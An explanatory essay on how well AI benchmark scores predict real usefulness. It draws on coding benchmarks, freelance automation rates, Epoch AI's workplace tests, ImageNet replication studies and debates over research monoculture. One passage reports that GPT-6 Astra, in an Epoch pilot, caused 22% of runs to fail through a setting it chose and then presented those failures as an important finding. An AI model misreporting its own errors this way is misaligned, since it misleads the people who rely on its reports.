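In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced larger tasks, more projects and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If an issue describes a fault that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, a thorough programmer fixes it in both places without being asked. Cognition tested the same eight models on the old and new versions.

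| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

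The best and worst models are 11 points apart on the old version and 28 points apart on the new one, where SWE-2 falls from third place to sixth. Someone choosing between the second and third models on the old list might have thought the cheaper one was good enough, but the new results suggest a large difference between them on bigger and less clearly specified jobs. Cognition made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change caused the new results.

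In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, while one that passes them all earns partial or full marks, depending on its quality. The score is therefore not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. A model that passed the blockers on 60 tasks out of 100 and earned 80% of the marks on each of those would score 48%. The share of Fable 5.2's changes that met the maintainers' minimum standard is at least 49.1% and probably higher.

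Cognition keeps the tasks secret to prevent contamination, which also makes it hard for outsiders to look for faults like those in SWE-bench. Epoch AI reviewed the previous version in *FrontierCode 1.1* and gave the verdict "Not enough info". That verdict is common. In its October round of reviews, Epoch AI verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, does publish each model's average cost per attempt next to its score, the kind of figure that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted leaderboards to require.

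### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a market test. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, graphic design, audio and data analysis. A paid professional has already completed each one. An AI agent attempts the same project, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. As Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

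The index has no hidden tests that could reject a solution for using the wrong name, and its projects are work that clients paid for, so demand for this kind of work doesn't have to be assumed. In its first results, in October 2025, the best agent matched the professionals on 2.5% of projects, while the best models at the time scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The two figures measure different kinds of work, so the software score could still be right, but the gap shows how little a high score on tidy programming problems implied about a design or video job.

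The rate has since risen quickly. The last three rows of the table come from Anthropic's November results.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |

With 240 projects, the standard error of the last figure is about 3 points, so luck cannot explain the rise. Part of the rise came from the stronger *scaffolding* that the Center for AI Safety used in its later tests. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model its tools and organises its steps. Clients benefit from better scaffolding as well as better models, but the results do not show how much the models themselves improved.

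In 13 months, the best systems went from matching professionals on one project in 40 to matching them on two in five. Usefulness has risen fast along with benchmark scores. Critics were right that the scores of 2025 overstated what systems could do for a paying client, but much of that practical ability followed within about a year.

Some of the delay may come from the time it takes to check the AI's work. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours. A studio gives it to an AI agent first, checks the result, and has the professional do the whole job if the result is not good enough. The table shows the average hours people would spend on each project if the studio accepted the agent's work at the index's rates.

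| Share of work accepted | Checking takes 1 hour | Checking takes 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10.8 | 14.8 |
| 15.8% | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| 41.3% | 6.9 | 10.9 |

At an acceptance rate of 2.5%, the agent wastes the studio's time unless checking its work takes less than 15 minutes. At 41.3%, it saves almost a third of the time if checking takes an hour, but still loses time if checking takes five hours. The agent saves time when its acceptance rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time the whole job takes. A steady rise in a score can therefore bring no benefit for a long while and then a considerable one, and when this happens depends on the job. The example leaves out the agent's price. It also assumes that the studio starts again when it rejects the agent's work, and repairing that work instead would make the agent useful sooner.

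### Work that is nearly good enough

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had the same tools and background material as an employee. Epoch graded each result against a list of the qualities it expects from its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

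The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

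GPT-6 Astra's mistake shows why an average can overstate the value of such work. A report could meet most of the criteria, with sound code and clear prose, and still have a false main finding. An editor who trusted the 65% might publish it. Hong and colleagues also caution that 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier criteria first.

The test is nevertheless slightly harsher than it looks. Epoch removed basic chart-making from it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If evaluators remove each task once a model can do it, models will always appear unable to do the job when tested on the remaining tasks, however much of it they have taken over.

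By November, newer models had set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two leaders and four other models on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for Epoch's employees. A model can be useful well below that standard, since a good first draft may save an employee hours even if it needs revision. Epoch's test does not measure the time saved this way.

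### How practitioners use scores

People who choose AI systems for a living seem to know that a score is incomplete. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. They included academics, industry researchers, policy analysts and product developers. Almost regardless of field, the interviewees were comfortable using scores to compare models, but they differed on whether a better score was enough to settle a decision.

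The academics interviewed generally considered public benchmarks a suitable measure of research progress. Interviewees in product development and policy often found them inadequate for substantial decisions, because the benchmarks had unclear goals or did not resemble real use. The interviewees had arrived through practice at the distinction Thompson and King drew in 1992 between progress evaluation and adequacy evaluation.

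A low score could also stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee that the company would deploy it. Hardy and colleagues compare this to environmental science, where benchmarks for chemicals in water help officials set aside negligible hazards and decide which others to investigate.

When a benchmark is easier than the job, it is reasonable to treat a low score as stronger evidence than a high one. A model that fails tidy, well-described problems will probably fail untidy ones, while a model that passes them may still lack something the job requires. Relying on low scores to rule models out is riskier when the tests are faulty. A company that used SWE-bench Verified to screen models could have rejected one that solved problems correctly but used different function names than the tests required, and kept one that had memorized the answers.

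Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital. All had accuracy figures based on experts' labels, and none met the expectations those figures had created. Such cases help explain why many practitioners went on to build private tests from their own work. A private test costs more and allows no comparison with other organisations, but it requires fewer assumptions because it uses the organisation's existing tasks and standard.

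There were only 19 interviews, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks and participants' suggestions, so the interviews can't show how common each attitude is. They took place in September 2024, before most of the improvement on freelance projects. A product manager who tested a model on the company's own tasks in 2024 and rejected it would need to run the test again, because the result may not have held a year later.

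## Have benchmarks advanced research or narrowed it?

A benchmark that misleads a company choosing a system may still help researchers decide which of two methods to pursue, because it only has to rank the methods correctly. Defenders argue that benchmarks let researchers compare methods quickly, cheaply and often correctly. Critics reply that researchers stop working on anything that would not rank well.

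### Cheap entry and quick comparison

In the late 1980s, the graduate student David Aha created a collection of datasets that anyone could download, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Newcomers could then test a learning method on the same examples as an established laboratory. The statistician David Donoho calls the modern form of this practice "frictionless reproducibility". *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. A student can download a rival's program, change one part and run it on the same data to see whether the score rises, without asking anyone for help.

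A shared test can also help a method that experts look down on. In 1987 DARPA compared two speech recognition systems, a Carnegie Mellon system built on hand-written rules and a statistical model from BBN. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, report that theory-minded linguists had derided statistical models as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams competing, it beat the rule-based system decisively. If researchers had still been judging methods by reputation, the statistical approach would probably have taken longer to gain acceptance.

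Public tests also make empty claims harder to sustain, and Liberman credits Charles Wayne's emphasis on evaluation at DARPA with keeping the field funded for decades. But tests protect less against empty claims when companies choose which results to publicise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers highlight are mostly "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product. The makers of these benchmarks often claim to measure knowledge or reasoning in general, but mostly test science and mathematics.

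Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, responded to Donoho with a less flattering description of the same practice. As Lotfi and colleagues quote him, machine learning resembles a huge genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies the best candidates so far and keeps whatever scores higher. Researchers make rapid progress on goals they can approach in small, measurable steps and ignore the others. Donoho and Recht agree that progress is fast, but their exchange leaves open how valuable the ignored goals are.

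### Rankings that survive a new test

Even the speed would be of little use if the rankings were wrong, and statisticians had reason to expect that they would be. Researchers who repeatedly see results on the same test set can end up fitting their methods to its chance features. Textbooks advise keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers publish theirs online. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories.

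In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks but says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". He says they worked because rankings often carry over to new data even when scores do not.

The best evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave workers the original labelling instructions. They tested more than 60 models on the new images.

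| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress, yet the models' ranking hardly changed. The main change was at the top, where PNASNet and NASNet had been only 0.4 points apart. The original ranking was therefore good evidence that ResNet was better than AlexNet, but not that one of the two leaders was better than the other.

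Chance could not explain the fall, because 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. If developers had gradually fitted their models to the old images, later models should have lost the most, since they came out of more rounds of tuning. They lost slightly less. The results on ImageNet lie close to a straight line:

New accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the original ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the figure was 1.7 points. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder. The rankings therefore don't reflect serious overfitting, but the scores look fragile, because a small difference in how people selected the photographs changed them by more than ten points.

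The two test sets were meant to be alike, but Hardt also cites a tougher check called ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size and otherwise differs from it as much as possible. Researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This finding is more useful for research because it applies to the methods themselves and not just to particular trained models.

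### Do rankings of language models hold up too?

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) describes new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. On text from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon, people's average F-measure was at most 3 points lower than on Wikipedia, but the models' scores fell substantially on two of the three sources. As with ImageNet, the original scores were a poor guide to performance on other material.

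For large language models, the ranking is also less secure. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems made to resemble the popular benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading ones lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had seen those problems in training. Such uneven losses can change the ranking, unlike the nearly equal losses on ImageNet. But even the worst affected models could solve many of the new problems.

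Hardt traces the difference to training data. ImageNet entrants all trained on the same images, but language model developers each collect their own text, so a weaker model may score higher because it has had more training relevant to the test. He suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a form of this on two mathematics benchmarks that ranked models differently. After training on each task, the models ranked in much the same order on both. Researchers can use such a ranking to compare methods, but customers will get the model without the extra training.

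Other recent results suggest that large differences between models are more likely than small ones to persist when the test changes. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe responses under different benchmark and scoring setups. Across these setups, the standard deviation of each model's rank was at most 0.78 places for the six most stable models. For the other seven, in the middle and lower part of the order, it was between 1.30 and 2.57.

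Rewording the questions can also change how models rank. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tested models that convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and compared their rankings before and after rewording. On average, about 22% of pairs of models switched order for English (a Kendall's tau of 0.555, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones) and about 12% for multilingual data (0.761).

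*FrontierMat* (2026), a materials science benchmark, reports a ranking that looks firmer. GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of 10,000 redrawn samples of the problems. All the samples came from the same pool, so this rules out luck in the sampling but doesn't show that a rebuilt test would rank the models in the same order. The conclusion from ImageNet therefore applies only partly to language models, and least of all to averages over many varied tasks, whose rankings Zhang and Hardt found unstable.

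### Numbers without explanations

Researchers can still learn very little from a correct ranking. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) recalls a conference talk by an industrial researcher who reported good results but whose employer would not let him explain how he got them. Church thought conferences should reject such papers, especially when the numbers were good. He saw a new version of the problem with neural networks, because even the authors didn't know how their systems worked.

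Church would keep leaderboards, but he wants authors to treat a high score as the start of a discussion about why the method works. He complains that busy reviewers look for the bold number in the results table instead. A demand for scores can also lead reviewers to reject good work. The information retrieval conference SIGIR rejected the paper on PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine. When Church criticised the decision years later, prominent members of that community defended the rejection, saying the paper's evaluation was inadequate.

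Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, use "SOTA-chasing" to describe papers that report state-of-the-art (SOTA) scores but add little of lasting value. One of their examples is a popular test in which models predict the next word in text from the Penn Treebank. A placeholder had replaced most of the content words, so the scores partly measured how well models predicted it.

Participants in TREC, a long-running series of shared tasks in information retrieval, promise not to advertise their results. One TREC overview grouped the entries by method and found that pretrained language models beat other neural networks, which beat traditional methods. Anyone designing a search engine could use that finding. By contrast, the results page for MRQA, a shared task that drew on 18 question-answering datasets, opened with a leaderboard and congratulated the winners. The organisers could instead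 have investigated which kinds of training question help with which kinds of test.

Both events scored systems on common data, so scoring alone can't explain shallow research. Church and Kordoni blame a lack of long-term leadership and a reviewing process that sends papers to people outside the subject. An unqualified reviewer can still check whether a score is the highest, so authors supply one. Their argument is plausible, but it relies on examples and their long experience, and they don't estimate how many papers are pointless. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, go further and reject tables of scores outright, partly because of their environmental harm and their role in social inequality.

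Insisting on explanations has drawbacks too. In a 2017 prize speech, Recht and Ali Rahimi likened deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, retorted that ignoring a working method because nobody has a theory of it is like searching for lost keys under a street light, almost the same story Prange had told to warn against bad metrics.

The value of an unexplained success depends on what people need. Structural biologists had long held a competition to predict protein shapes, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved that task. Koch and Peterson point out that it brought scientists no closer to understanding how proteins fold. AlphaFold is enormously useful to people who need to know a protein's shape, but researchers studying the folding process still have most of their work to do.

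### A research monoculture

Koch and Peterson make the broadest historical case that benchmarks narrowed the field. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced formal evaluation at DARPA, and studied archives, old editorials and recorded talks. They also estimated how fast papers on each of five approaches to AI were appearing, by searching for related keywords in about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

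Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while output on other approaches stayed roughly level and so made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field. Koch and Peterson call the result a *monoculture*, like a farm that grows a single very productive crop. They argue that when a record score is the surest route to publication, the safest plan is to make small improvements to the current best method.

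The tests may also be concentrated among a few institutions. In an AIhub interview about a 2021 study that Koch co-wrote, one of the researchers says that about 12 of some 400 institutions created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

Koch and Peterson's own history shows that benchmarks alone didn't produce the monoculture. For about 25 years after 1987, researchers competed on benchmarks while decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks went in and out of fashion. Data and computing power were limited, so no method was far ahead on accuracy. Reviewers also valued qualities other than accuracy. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could stand out by learning from little data. Tables of final accuracy have since largely replaced these plots.

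The variety ended when bigger networks, trained on more data, became a dependable way to raise scores. Google and Facebook had the money and data to build them. A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and large networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were good at, and researchers had few other ways to judge these networks because they were so hard to understand.

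A defender could reply that a field should concentrate on what works. Any harm depends on whether the neglected methods would have given users something they lack, such as explanations or lower electricity use, which can't be determined from the publication counts. Koch and Peterson themselves say that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up much of their freedom to set the agenda, and they think the question of whether a monoculture is better or worse than ordinary basic science can't be answered.

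### Were neural networks held back?

Lotfi and colleagues are more worried about ideas that disappear before they prove useful. They borrow the term *exaptation* from biology, where it means that a trait that evolved for one use later becomes important for another. Graphics processors, for example, were designed for uses such as computer games and later became the machines that train neural networks. An idea can find a new use only if somebody keeps working on it, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this less likely. They call this effect the "exaptation tax".

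One of their main examples is the neglect of neural networks around 2000, when support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the time. The interviewees who told Gururaja and colleagues that the demand for quick results had held networks back made the same complaint. But AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had nearly the same design as LeNet, a network from 1989, and differed mainly in size. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. AlexNet's makers trained it on 1.3 million labelled images, using graphics processors.

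Researchers in the 1990s had no labelled collection of that size. Training was slow and unreliable, and custom chips to speed it up were too expensive. Andrew Ng and his students did not show until 2007 that graphics processors could speed up training. A more patient funder could have kept more people working on networks, but could not have given them the computers of 2012. The lack of data and computing power therefore explains most of the delay.

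An earlier slump also counts against the benchmark explanation. Interest in neural networks collapsed after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that the simplest networks could not solve certain problems. The US government was then funding leading AI researchers generously, with few conditions and no benchmarks. Criticism from rival experts set back neural networks at least as much in that period as low scores did later.

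Benchmarks may still have delayed progress on neural networks by some years. Fewer people worked on the networks while they scored poorly. With more people, somebody might have tried graphics processors or collected a large dataset sooner.

Neural machine translation has a similar history. Lotfi and colleagues date early versions to 1997, but statistical systems dominated until neural networks became competitive around 2014. BLEU appeared only in 2002, so it can't explain the first five years of the delay. After that, new methods were at a disadvantage because statistical systems had been tuned for years, and a newcomer had to match them at once to look worthwhile. But Lotfi and colleagues accept that neural translation also needed more computing power, more data and better training methods, and that benchmarks "eventually validated it".

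Both disputes ended with a win on a benchmark. AlexNet's error rate was more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that three leading neural network researchers later named its success as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning that only striking results on a familiar test could overcome. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. Pretrained language models' results on GLUE later persuaded sceptics in much the same way.

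### What the historical record can't show

Wilson's claim is as hard to test as the critics' claims, because nobody can observe how research in the 1990s would have gone without benchmarks. Computers became far more powerful and datasets far larger over the same decades, so comparing the field before and after 1987 can't isolate the effect of benchmarks.

The critics' examples are also all ideas that eventually succeeded. An idea that vanished for good would leave little trace, and historians who found one could not tell whether it would have worked. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare their case to conservation biology, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison supports keeping some variety but doesn't establish how much. And unlike extinct species, most abandoned ideas survive in print, where later researchers can find them. The mathematics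 behind modern network training, for example, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis that didn't mention neural networks.

### Remedies and their costs

None of the main critics proposes giving up scored tests. Lotfi and colleagues want to supplement them in several ways, while *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* instead calls for a single live, quality-controlled framework.

| Proposal | Intended benefit | Main cost |
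|---|---|---|
| Conferences rank papers separately by novelty and by benchmark results, and accept the best on each list | A new idea can appear before it beats established methods | More work for reviewers, who agree less about novelty than about a score |
| Some venues accept work without comparisons | Researchers can ask questions that no benchmark covers | Weak work is harder to detect |
| Funders support projects for longer | Ideas have time to mature | Funders learn late that a project has failed |
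| One organisation runs a common, supervised benchmark | Comparisons are harder to manipulate | One choice of tasks influences the whole field |

A single evaluation framework would address cheating and leaked answers but would probably make a research monoculture worse. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that the choice of tasks can favour some kinds of model over others, and that when scores are averaged, a bad result on one task can ruin the overall score of an otherwise good model.

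Separate rankings for novelty would help only if the reviewers were competent to judge it. Church and Kordoni report that one reviewing round in November 2021 received about 3,000 papers and had too few editors to correct the automatic assignment of papers to reviewers. They would first restore subject committees, whose chairs know the experts in their area. That order seems right, because new instructions won't help a tired reviewer from another subject recognise a promising idea.

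Conferences already accept some papers with unproven ideas. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method of producing images, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

Long-term funding has the clearest track record, and it is mixed. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million with few conditions, and similar grants to a few elite universities followed for decades. Senior researchers remember this "patient money" fondly. But according to a DARPA-commissioned history cited by Koch and Peterson, programme managers often could not assess the research and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked. Students of a few famous professors were by far the most likely to get grants. By the late 1980s, researchers had failed to meet large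 promises and much of the funding had disappeared, although slow computers were also to blame.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that if they are wrong, their proposals will cause only "some inefficiency". The collapse of the 1980s suggests that the harm can be greater when a whole field works without firm tests. The time limits and later check on results that Lotfi and colleagues propose would reduce the risk, as would reserving only part of the budget for such work.

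The case for protected research is strongest for work on whether AI systems are safe and whether people can understand them. People can agree on whether a photograph shows a dog, but they have to decide what should count as safe, and there is no long record showing that today's safety scores track safety. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* reports unstable middle ranks, which is consistent with this concern. Funders who can afford only a little protected research would therefore have more reason to support this work than research on tasks with an agreed right answer.
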